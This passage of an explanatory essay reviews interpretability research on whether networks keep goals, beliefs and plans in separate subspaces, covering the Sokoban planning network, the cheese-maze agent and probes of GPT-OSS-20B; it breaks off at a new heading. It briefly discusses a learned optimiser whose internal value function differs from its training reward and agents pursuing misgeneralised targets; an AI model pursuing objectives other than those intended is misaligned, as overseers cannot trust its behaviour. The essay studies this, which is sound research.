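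The size of the goal block can also suggest whether it holds a destination or a full policy. In a town with ten roads that may each be open or closed, a full policy would need an entry for each of 1,024 combinations, and with twenty roads it would need more than a million. A small block that still works under all of them probably leaves some of the planning to later layers. When the steering has only two states, a policy is as easy to store as a goal, and the difference appears only when someone wants to send the driver somewhere new. If the block holds a destination, they need to change only that, but if it holds a policy, they have to work out the right action for every belief themselves.

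## Whether training separates variables on its own

Engineers usually train a network on its outputs alone, so training does not directly reward it for storing goals separately from beliefs. Separate storage may still arise because it is efficient. If training reliably separated these variables, a failure to find separate blocks would be good evidence that a network lacks those variables. Otherwise, the failure may only reflect the network's size or its training data.

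### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

Suppose a network tracks five uncertain variables, each with three possible states. They have 3^5 = 243 combinations, so tracking the probability of every combination takes 242 numbers (the last follows because probabilities sum to 1). Tracking the variables separately takes two numbers each, or 10 in all.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these a network learns. They ran five hidden processes side by side, each producing one of three or four symbols at every step. They gave each of the 432 possible combinations of five symbols its own arbitrary token, so nothing in the data showed that the tokens had parts. Small transformers learned to predict the next token.

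Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the last layer's activations. After training, 11 did. The expected number is 10 if the network tracks each variable separately and 135 if it tracks every combination. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few to track every combination, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain the separation.

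To find each process's subspace, the researchers varied one process while holding the symbols of the other four fixed. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions in total but together spanned only 12, so they overlapped slightly. Only the two main directions of each subspace were close to perpendicular to those of the others. The split was already present in the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.

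This is good evidence that training can separate variables nobody labelled. But it comes from measuring where information lay, not from swapping one process's subspace and checking that the predictions changed as they should.

### When separate tracking loses information

Tracking the processes separately is exact if they are conditionally independent, meaning that each token the network sees updates the state of each process without linking it to the others. The processes can still influence one another. In a second experiment, each process's rules depended on the symbol from the process before it. The network again settled at about 10 dimensions, because the tokens revealed those symbols.

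The steering agent shows how the condition can fail. Suppose a network watches a driver from outside, with all four combinations of goal and belief equally likely. If the wheel turns right, either the driver wants to go right and trusts the steering, or it wants to go left and thinks the steering is reversed. These two explanations are equally likely, so if the network tracks goal and belief separately, each stays at 50-50 and the link between them is lost. If the network then learns that the driver thinks the steering is reversed, it can't infer that the goal is "left". A network that reads the instruction and the result of the test turn doesn't have this problem, because each input bears on only one variable. So goals and beliefs might separate in an agent but not in a network that learns about agents by watching them.

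Shai and colleagues broke the condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. A genuine token gives information about all five processes and a random one about none. An observer can't tell which is which, so its estimates of the five become linked. At every noise level up to 50 per cent, the networks' representations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, although this form lost some accuracy. When noise was at most 5 per cent, the representations stayed close to this form. At higher levels, they gradually spread into more dimensions and the networks' predictions improved.

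The researchers interpret this as a built-in bias towards separation. A simpler explanation that also fits is that gradient descent learns facts about single processes first because they improve the predictions more than the links between processes do. In that case, an agent might keep its variables separate early in training and merge them later if merging improved its performance.

The result was weaker in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a fixed-size state forward. With 32 dimensions, a simple recurrent network matched the transformers, but with 64 it used about 16 dimensions instead of 10. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, also found mixed results. Their networks saw a number of tokens and had to produce the same number in response. The researchers looked for separate perpendicular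 subspaces for the count and for the phase of the task (watching or responding). The networks matched this structure very well, only approximately or not at all, depending on their architecture, their size and seemingly minor changes to the task. The shallow transformers kept no running count and recomputed it from the earlier tokens at every step.

### Goals and beliefs, but not plans

None of these networks was an agent, so extending the results to agents is an inference. An agent's goal g and its beliefs b can often vary independently. For example, a driver may be told to go left or right with either kind of steering, and the input indicates both the instruction and the kind of steering. In such cases, the theory gives a reason to expect separate subspaces for g and b.

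The goal g and the belief b together determine the plan p (p = g XOR b), so a network that tracks g and b already has all the information it needs to compute p. It may do this in a separate block or only at the output. A researcher who finds g and b in separate subspaces therefore cannot assume that p has its own subspace too.

The need to compute a plan can also interfere with how a network stores the goal. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied two concepts, shape and colour, with two values each. They measured the direction from "circle" to "square" among red objects and again among blue ones, and used the cosine of the angle between the two directions as an alignment score. For the driver, the equivalent is to compare the direction from "left" to "right" under normal and reversed steering. A score of 1 means that the same direction sets the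 goal whatever the belief, and 0 means that the two directions are perpendicular.

For a simple linear network, they derived the score at the end of training:

alignment = (1 − √(m × n)) ÷ (1 + √(m × n))

Here m is the strength of the interaction between the two concepts in the inputs, divided by the strength of the concept being measured, and n is the same ratio in the targets the network has to produce. The interaction is the part of a pattern that depends only on whether the two concepts match. For the driver, this is the plan. The alignment is perfect if either m or n is zero, and 0.6 if both are 0.25. If the plan is the network's only target, the goal has no strength of its own in the targets, so n grows without limit. As long as the inputs contain some interaction, the alignment then approaches −1, which means that the goal's direction reverses whenever the belief changes. A unit that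 holds p behaves this way, since switching the goal to "right" raises p under normal steering and lowers it under reversed steering.

Real networks are nonlinear and don't always reach perfect alignment. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the alignment score rose, fell and then levelled off well below 1. Lower alignment makes a probe trained in one context less accurate in another. By their approximation, if the two values lie four standard deviations apart, such a probe is wrong 2 per cent of the time at an alignment of 1 and 16 per cent at 0.5. A goal probe trained only on drivers with normal steering could fail in this way when the steering is reversed.

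### More features than dimensions

Shai and colleagues' larger networks had more dimensions than they needed. Language models represent many features and may not have a dimension for each. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows what can happen in that case, using small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

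The most even arrangement of three features in a plane is a triangle, with 120 degrees between directions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses rock, paper and scissors as an example, with rock along (0.5, 0.866), paper along (0.5, −0.866) and scissors along (−1, 0). The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5.

| Active features | Activations | Rock reading | Paper reading | Scissors reading |
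|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rock | (0.5, 0.866) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| rock and paper | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, units that turn negative numbers into zero recover it perfectly. When two are active, each reads at half strength, so adding rock to a state that contains paper lowers the paper reading from 1 to 0.5. When all three are active, the activations are the same as when none are. The three features therefore do not have separate subspaces, but the network still makes no errors on inputs that contain only one feature.

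This breaks disjointness only if features of different variables share the plane. Ivanov and colleagues add a coin, with heads and tails at opposite ends of a third, perpendicular axis. The three dimensions then hold five features but only two variables, the hand and the coin, and each variable has its own subspace. Similarly, an agent's network could represent thousands of possible destinations in a few dimensions, and the overlap would stay inside the goal's block.

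Ivanov and colleagues contrast this with features that share a direction only because they rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. An agent might store a goal it seldom has along the same direction as a belief that seldom matters. Swaps on ordinary inputs would miss this overlap, because it would show up only in the unusual situations that involve both. A driver's goal and belief matter on every run, so they are unlikely to share a direction for this reason.

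Features that often occur together can also share directions because one helps the network to restore the other. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and then restore lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so the networks gave them overlapping directions, and "December" helped to restore "Christmas". Such sharing was more common when the networks had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. In a simpler test, 12 correlated features became perpendicular once the network had 12 dimensions.

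If most drivers with reversed steering in the training data were also told to go right, a network with little spare capacity could save room by storing part of the goal and part of the belief along a shared direction. This would barely affect its outputs, but anyone who set the goal along that direction would also shift the belief. Both sets of experiments used toy networks trained only to compress and restore their inputs, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. Still, the experiments suggest that separation depends on how much spare capacity a network has, as well as on what it learns.

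### Variables that need several dimensions

A variable can also be hard to isolate because it occupies more than one dimension. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) searched image networks for groups of directions instead of single ones. In DINOv3, a large image model, a typical concept occupied two to four dimensions, even when the researchers allowed it 16.

They also re-examined a well-known set of curve-detecting units in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. A single block of directions covered every orientation, and the activations traced a loop as the curve rotated. The network had seemed to have many separate curve detectors because each unit responds to a narrow range of orientations. Earlier methods had cut the loop into pieces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes similar paths in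 the language model Llama 3.1 8B for concepts that come in a sequence, such as the days of the week.

These findings are evidence against giving each variable one direction, but not against giving each one a block. Fel and colleagues assume that activations are sums of contributions from a few blocks, which is close to what disjointness requires. The case against single directions is also open to dispute. According to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), a curved shape can arise from one-dimensional features that tend to be active together, such as twelve features for the months.

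Larger blocks are harder to keep separate. In a layer with 768 dimensions, blocks of three dimensions can all stay separate only if no more than 256 are active at once. A belief that amounts to a map of a city would need far more than three dimensions, so it would be more likely to overlap with other variables than a goal with two possible values.

### The same picture from two different networks

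In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that good performance implies well-organised internal representations. They compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so what any unit computes can be displayed as an image.

The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Left-right symmetry appears in its early layers, and different units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The researchers then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce the picture, using ordinary gradient descent. It succeeded, but its units show a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the output,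 and changing any weight distorts the whole skull.

Kumar and colleagues call the second network's representation fractured because it stores one fact, the shape of half a face, in several unconnected pieces. They also call it entangled because features that should be independent change together. A fractured goal would resemble the one in the steering network with two goal units, where swapping either unit changed the action only under some beliefs.

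A rotation might reveal order that isn't visible in the individual units. The researchers consider this unlikely, because the disorder persisted when they looked along the main directions of variation and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. But these checks do not rule it out, because neither is a trained search for separate subspaces.

A difference in training data may explain why this result seems to contradict that of Shai and colleagues. Their five processes varied independently in every sequence. The skull network saw only one picture, so the width of the mouth never changed and nothing in training distinguished it from the image's other properties. The people who bred the original had chosen among many variants. Kumar and colleagues blame the pursuit of a single fixed objective more than gradient descent itself. This suggests that an agent whose goal never changed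 during training is unlikely to have a separate block for that goal.

### Combinations that never occur

Goals and beliefs may each vary widely even if some combinations of them never occur. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when such missing combinations cause individual units to mix two variables. They studied networks whose activations cannot be negative and whose training penalises large activations and weights. For these networks, they found the representation with the lowest total penalty that still lets a linear function recover each variable.

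The driver's goal, g, and belief, b, can be used to compare separate units with a mixed one. Measured from their averages, g and b each range from −0.5 to 0.5 when all four combinations are equally common. A unit that stores only g or only b therefore needs a constant of 0.5 added to it so that it never goes negative. In this simple case, the comparison depends only on the sum of the squared constants, which is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the two separate units. A mixed unit that stores g + b can reach −1, so it needs a constant of 1, whose square is 1, and the comparison favors separate units.

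If the same layer also has to store the plan, three separate units would carry a total penalty of 0.75. But g, b and p can never all be 1, because p is 0 when g and b are both 1. Their sum therefore never rises more than 0.5 above its average, so a unit whose activity falls as the sum rises needs a constant of only 0.5, which carries a penalty of 0.25. Mixing now has the smaller penalty, so the theory predicts at least some mixed units in a layer that holds all three variables, even though every pair of them is statistically independent.

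A missing combination of goal and belief has a similar effect. Suppose the training data never includes a driver who wants to go right with reversed steering, and the other three combinations are equally common. The full condition, which also takes correlations into account, then favours mixing again, because a unit that switches on only for "left and normal", like a unit in the lookup table, saves energy. If the fourth combination occurs even occasionally, separate units again use the least energy, although a network that is allowed small errors may not fit very rare cases.

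Experiments on more complex networks followed the same pattern. Removing combinations in which both variables take extreme values made units mix the variables far more than adding correlations that kept those combinations. In the experiment closest to goals and beliefs, Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to output their own position and their displacement from a reward. Different units represented the two variables as long as some rooms had rewards in random places. When every room had its reward in one of two fixed places, so that some combinations of reward and position never arose, the units mixed the variables. This matches a difference between two sets of recordings from animals' brains.

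The theory is about individual units, not subspaces. It requires that a linear function can recover each variable, so a layer whose units mix variables can still pass the version of disjointness that allows rotation and stretching. If a combination of values is missing, a search for separate units would therefore fail before a search for separate directions did. Researchers can also see mixing where there is none if they leave a variable out of the analysis. Dorrell and colleagues analysed a network that tracked three objects as if there were only two. Units that followed the third object seemed to mix the other two, because the objects' positions were correlated.

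Missing combinations create a further problem for agents that no choice of coordinates can solve. Without the case of "right and reversed", the driver's plan is 1 whenever g or b is 1, so a network that computes g OR b makes no errors in training. It could keep g and b in separate units and still have no planner that properly accounts for reversed steering. Swapping in the missing combination would make it turn the wheel right, when the correct plan is to turn left.

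## Goals, plans and world models found in trained agents

Researchers have studied the internals of three trained agents closely enough to compare them with the disjointness requirement: a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, an older network that runs through mazes, and a language model that navigates a grid.

### Where the Sokoban network keeps its plans

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled room. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel has one unit per board square. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and its activations carry over to the next move.

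The researchers looked through all 96 channels by hand and sorted them by what they seemed to track:

- 59 path channels hold the plan (20 for pushes of boxes, 10 for the player's own steps and 29 for several directions together);
- 8 channels pick out the next move;
- 8 entity channels mark the targets, and sometimes the boxes or the player;
- 21 channels resisted labelling.

A path channel works like arrows drawn on the board. If the "push right" channel is strongly active at a square, the network will push a box right from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store both plans when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions.

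To check the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous move, then let the network refill them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels explains only a small part of the difference.

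This is good evidence that the path channels store plans, but it is little evidence of how much the network relies on the entity channels. The targets stay in view throughout a level, so the network can refill an entity channel immediately. In an informal check, knocking out a single entity channel changed what happened on 18 of 20 levels.

The researchers also edited channels to change the agent's next move, and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

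| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Direction from a linear probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Direction from a linear probe for player moves | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores for the next-move channels are the least informative, because those channels come just before the output and would control the action even in an agent with no plan. The path channels are further back, so their score of 86 per cent is more informative. The player's channels affect the action only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers did not filter out the other cases, which lowered the score for the player's channels.

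The probes were directions fitted to predict the plan. In this network, they did worse than its individual channels because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

### How a plan grows

The network builds its plans with kernels, the small grids of weights through which a unit reads the squares around it. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out the main steps from the weights themselves:

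1. Kernels that read the board place short pieces of path next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the pieces meet. The kernels that continue straight ahead are stronger than those that turn a corner, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it.
3. Walls produce negative activations. The same extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets another route take over.
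4. If two directions compete for the same square, their channels inhibit each other and the stronger one survives.

To test the account of backtracking, the researchers changed the negative activations at dead ends to positive ones. In the long-term channels, this stopped the neighbouring piece of path from fading in 85 per cent of cases. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. In the short-term channels, the change prevented fading in only 49 per cent of cases, perhaps because negative activations there also play a part in the competition between directions.

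The extension kernels contain part of a world model. The kernel for "push right" passes activation to the square on the right because that is where the box would end up. Like the driver's rule for reversed steering, this knowledge is in the weights, so swaps cannot change it. When the researchers strengthened the kernels that carry the hidden state forward, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained on 10-by-10 boards. That edit lets plans extend further but doesn't change how the network represents the effect of a push. A better test of the world model would be to rewrite a kernel so that it represents a push as moving a box two squares, and see whether the plans change to match.

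In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a similar network they had trained separately. Their linear probes used the 32 channels of one layer at a single square to predict which way the next box would leave that square, or which way the player would enter it. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes that grew from both ends. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the predictions kept getting more accurate, as expected if the network was still working on its plan.

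They then built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long route. By adding the probes' directions to the activations, they marked the short route as "never" and pointed the agent towards the long one. This worked in 95, 90 and 99 per cent of attempts at the three layers for the player's route, and in 56, 73 and 81 per cent for the box's. Random directions of similar size worked in at most 34 per cent.

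### Separate channels in shared layers

The Sokoban network clearly fails a requirement that each component have its own layer. Every layer represents box paths and targets, and Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent by intervening on any one layer.

Individual channels come closer to keeping beliefs and plans separate. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reproduce each channel's activations from 5 features of the current board and 12 features of future moves. For entity channels, the correlation with the real activations was 0.77, and 0.71 using only the current-board features. For box channels it was 0.66, but only 0.21 using the current-board features alone. So what these features could predict was mostly about the present in entity channels and mostly about the future in box channels, which is roughly the division between belief and plan.

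At least two channels violate disjointness by unit, though. One has positive activation at targets and negative activation at squares the boxes will cross. Another responds to boxes, walls and possible routes to the targets. The 21 unlabelled channels may also violate it.

A linear recoding might fix this. Other channels mark targets more purely, so subtracting their activations from a mixed channel could leave the plan. It is still unknown whether the whole board and the whole plan would fit into separate subspaces, because neither group trained a rotation on swaps. Their probes show the weaker result that the plan is linearly readable.

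Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four more networks trained from different random starts, so the pattern does not seem to be specific to one training run.

### A value function inside the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues also interpret the path channels as a value function, which measures how good each possible push is. Targets send positive activation along a path, obstacles send negative activation, and the network chooses the path with the strongest activation. They conclude that the network is a real example of the learned optimiser Hubinger and colleagues described, with a value function that differs from its training reward.

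In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every move, so a short route scored higher than a long one. To test whether the activations reflect this, the researchers set up a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and started the network with both routes two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network normally chooses shorter routes because they join up first, and its activations do not seem to record length at all.

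The experiment supports the paper's account of how the network chooses, although it used one hand-made level and an artificial starting state. The result means that the plan and its value are not disjoint, because the same activation indicates both which way a box will go and how strongly the network favours that way. A causal model with separate variables for the plan and its value would fail here, while a model that merged them might fit well.

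It is less clear that the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The activations rank routes to a target, but the goal of reaching one comes from weights that start a path wherever the board shows a target. One can reasonably doubt that these weights explicitly represent anything.

### The maze network and its cheese

In an earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found what looked like a movable goal inside a network with 3.5 million parameters, which other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

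The researchers picked out 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network that were active where the cheese was, and copied their activations from one maze into another. This changed the agent's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. If the channels held only the cheese's location, copying them should have had almost no effect when that location was the same, so they also carry other information that affects the agent's move.

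Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. To measure this, the researchers took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the path to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit.

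The researchers concluded that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese. Everything later in the network depends on this layer, so the rest of the information about the cheese's location is probably in the layer's other 117 channels, unless the hand-made edits were cruder than the patterns that real cheese produces. Either way, the 11 channels recognisably represent the cheese's location, but they are not the whole block that does so. The study did not look for a subspace containing the rest.

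Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but "the cheese is here" is a belief. An agent that always wanted cheese but was wrong about its location would behave just like the edited one. In another experiment that supports this reading, they subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, and the agent became much less likely to go after the cheese. In many mazes, this had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

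The agent's choice between cheese and corner is the closest thing in the study to a goal that varies. Three distances in the maze predicted that choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". But a network that favours moves towards both places, and favours the cheese more strongly when it is nearby, would show the same pattern without storing which of the two is its current goal.

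### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal and colleagues, whose language model agent collected useless keys, also looked for the agent's beliefs in its activations. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, received the whole grid as text. The researchers recorded its activations at layers 7, 15 and 23 on three marker tokens at the end of the prompt, and again on the same markers after the model had written out its reasoning.

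They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of one square, which it had to label as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding beyond the edge. Repeating this for every square produced a map. A non-linear probe with 1,024 hidden units labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe got 39.1 per cent. The non-linear probe labelled the true goal square correctly 83 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the grid's size, but it often labelled the surrounding squares as the goal too.

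Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes its surroundings non-linearly. If so, a researcher who allows only linear recoding would have to say that this agent has no adequate world model, even though it usually reaches the goal.

The design of the linear probe undermines that conclusion. For each label, the probe adds a score from the activations to a score from the coordinates. The activations are the same for every square in a grid, so they shift the "wall" score relative to the "open" score by the same amount at each square. Only the coordinates determine which of two squares, A and B, has the higher "wall" score relative to "open", and that ordering is the same in every grid. For the probe to label both squares correctly, A must be higher when A is a wall and B is open, and B must be higher when the two are swapped. The probe therefore makes at least one mistake across the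 two grids, even if the model has a separate direction for the contents of every square.

A fairer linear test gives each square its own readout. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on the same language model, using 5 by 5 grids and a prompt that listed what the agent had seen so far. The linear readouts correctly labelled 96 per cent of squares as free, blocked or unseen, compared with about 61 per cent from guessing the most common label for each square. They got all 25 squares right in 72 per cent of cases. These grids are much smaller, and the two prompts present the map differently, so the model might still represent the larger maps in a partly non-linear way, but the 39.1 per cent result is not evidence that it does.

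### From the map to the next move

The contents of the activations changed while the model reasoned. The non-linear probe's map was about 75 per cent accurate before the reasoning and 60 per cent accurate after it, and the agent and the goal became harder to locate.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from the activations, all at once so that it could not guess later moves from earlier ones. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded before the agent's reasoning, and 66.5 per cent of the time from those recorded afterwards. For sequences of five moves or more, it did better with the activations from before the reasoning, but it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance.

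The activations therefore seem to shift from encoding a rough map of the grid towards encoding the next action. A researcher who assigned one block to the map and another to the plan would have to specify where in the text each assignment holds.

Swapping activations between runs gave a much less encouraging result than probing them. The researchers paired 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that the best move was different. Copying activations from one run to the other at layer 7, 15 or 23 changed the agent's move in none of 456 attempts, whether the researchers copied them at the grid tokens or at the markers they had probed. Copying activations at all layers at once always changed the move.

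Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that the information is distributed across layers. Another possibility is that information about the grid had already reached later tokens before the layer at which the copy took place. After the reasoning, the model can also use its own text, which may state the next move. Both explanations would leave the agent without a map in any single layer. If the requirement let a variable occupy several layers at once, researchers might still find a map, but the experiment does not show where its boundaries would be.

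### Plans and values that the model does not follow

A probe can also decode information that has little influence on what the agent does. Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to rank the four possible moves by how far the agent would then be from the goal, going round the obstacles it knew about. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe ranked the best move first in 99.7 per cent of situations. The model chose a worse move in 37.5 per cent of them, even though the probe was correct.

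Pushing the activations along the readout's direction had weak and inconsistent effects on the choice. Luo and colleagues got better results when they changed one square in the prompt from free to blocked, recorded how the activations changed, and learned an edit from the difference. Together with the readout, this edit raised the model's success rate from 58 to 64 per cent on 100 test maps. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent.

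The value of a move depends on both the goal and the map, just as the driver's plan depends on g and b, so finding that value in the network does not locate the goal or the map. The edit that worked also came from changing a belief about one square, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such a change may alter more than the values.

Other recent work also distinguishes information that can be read from a network from information that controls its output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict the future output of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting requires no plan. They say a model plans only if its representation of the planned word causes it to produce that word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies probes and swaps to three families of language models. In all three, information suitable for planning became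 readable at line breaks as model size increased, but swaps changed the later text only in some models.

A stricter test checks what the model does next with an edited value. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes language models trained to write down the state of a system with known rules, one step at a time. The researchers changed the internal representation of one written state and left the text alone. The models applied the next operation to the edited state, and their answers changed correctly when the operation was different. A goal in the steering example would have to meet the same standard, but this experiment edited a state of the system, which is closer to a belief.

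### Goals that never vary

The Sokoban network always had to put boxes on targets, the maze network was rewarded only for reaching cheese, and the language model was always instructed to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. Each agent's task stayed the same from run to run, although the location of the target, cheese or goal square changed.

In these agents, swaps can therefore locate the belief about where the target is and the plan for which route to take. The aim, if it is stored anywhere, is probably in the weights, as in the driver trained always to go right. So the eight entity channels in the Sokoban network are not a goal variable, even though editing one could send a box to a new square. The agent would make the same push whether the edit changed where it wants the box or where it thinks a target is.

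A modified game could show whether the supposed goal block holds the agent's goal or the locations of its targets. Suppose each level had red and blue targets, and a signal indicated which colour counted in that run. A researcher could copy the block from a run in which blue counted into a run on a different board in which red counted. If the block held the goal, the agent would push its boxes to the blue targets on the second board. If it held locations, the agent would push them to the squares where the blue targets had been on the first board.

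A language model would be easier to test, because a researcher can change its goal by changing the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B has already handled changing subgoals in grids where it needed a key to open a door, fetching the key, opening the door and reaching the goal in every run. But Arghal and colleagues trained their probes on the simpler task, which has only one goal.

At Google, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025) trained networks to predict the moves of agents that visited coloured places in a set order. Some agents moved on a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots. The agents' goals varied because the order differed between tasks, and the training data never stated the order.

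On the grid, a linear probe could read the agent's current destination from the middle of the network to the end, and its confidence rose as the agent's moves gave more evidence. The researchers also trained a linear controller for each destination, which altered the activations at one layer to make the network head there. By switching between controllers, they got the networks to complete longer tasks, in orders that never occurred in training. This worked best when the controllers acted near the middle of the network, even though the destination was still readable in later layers.

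This is the best evidence among these studies that a network trained on varied goals forms a variable for them. The walls were in random places, so the network must have combined the new destination with what it could see of the maze. However, using a controller is not quite the same as setting a variable, because what the controller adds to the activations depends on the activations already there, including any that carry beliefs, and because the researchers trained it to produce the right behaviour. To show that the destination has its own subspace, they would have to copy a fixed set of coordinates from one run to another and find that the agent changed its destination while its beliefs about the maze stayed the same.

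## Building or training agents with separate parts

Engineers can choose separate blocks of a network for the goal and the belief before training, then train the network to use them. They can also assemble the agent from separate programs that each do one job. In both cases, the parts share no units. It is still unclear whether each part does only its assigned job, and how much the separation reduces performance.

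### Training on swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the interchange intervention from a test into a training method, interchange intervention training. To apply it to the steering agent, an engineer would assign some units to the goal g and others to the belief b, and then repeat three steps:

1. Copy the values of g's units from a source run into a base run, as in a test.
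2. Measure how far the output is from the causal model's prediction. This is the loss.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss. The weights before g's units get two adjustments, one through each run, because both runs contributed to the output.

If the loss reaches zero on every pair, the network matches the causal model exactly.

A small network that computes AND shows what the method changes. Its hidden units are h1 = 0.45 × x1 + 0.05 × x2 and h2 = 0.05 × x1 + 0.5 × x2, and it outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1. It gets all four inputs right, but 6 of the 32 possible swaps fail. For example, combining h1 from the input (1, 0), which is 0.45, with h2 from (0, 1), which is 0.5, gives 0.95, so the network outputs "false" although both variables are 1. After a single training update, all 32 swaps succeed. The new h1 is 0.5012 × x1 + 0.05 × x2, so it still depends slightly on x2, but this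 no longer changes the output.

On larger networks, the method improved performance as well as separation. In one task, an image showed four handwritten digits, and the first digit determined which of the other three the network should report. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions. A normally trained network got 99 per cent of the training images right but none of the test images. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the test images was 21 per cent. Interchange intervention training raised the test accuracy to 94 per cent and the IIA to 95 per cent.

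Much of that gain came from an extra kind of swap, which copied a digit from one position's block into another's. Without it, the IIA was 99 per cent on the training images and 17 per cent on the test images. A network can therefore keep its variables apart on its training inputs but mix them up on unfamiliar ones. Each block also had to lie directly above its own digit, and blocks nearer the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) likewise warns that assigning variables to different parts can give different results.

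The experiment closest to an agent used a network that was given a command and a grid and produced the moves to the object the command described. Geiger and colleagues assigned 25 units each to the target's size, colour and shape in one layer, and 50 units each to the horizontal and vertical distances to it in another. The IIA rose from 44 to 71 per cent on unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape, but only from 0.3 to 5 per cent on routes of unfamiliar length. The distances depend on the command as well as the grid, so even with a perfect score, the agent's beliefs about the grid would not have had a block of their own.

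The method requires someone to write down the causal model first, so it suits an engineer who wants to specify how an agent stores its goal, but not a researcher who wants to discover how an existing agent stores one. Training for good behaviour alone would not have produced the structure. In a language task, training on extra examples gave perfect answers but very low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

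### Confining what each example can change

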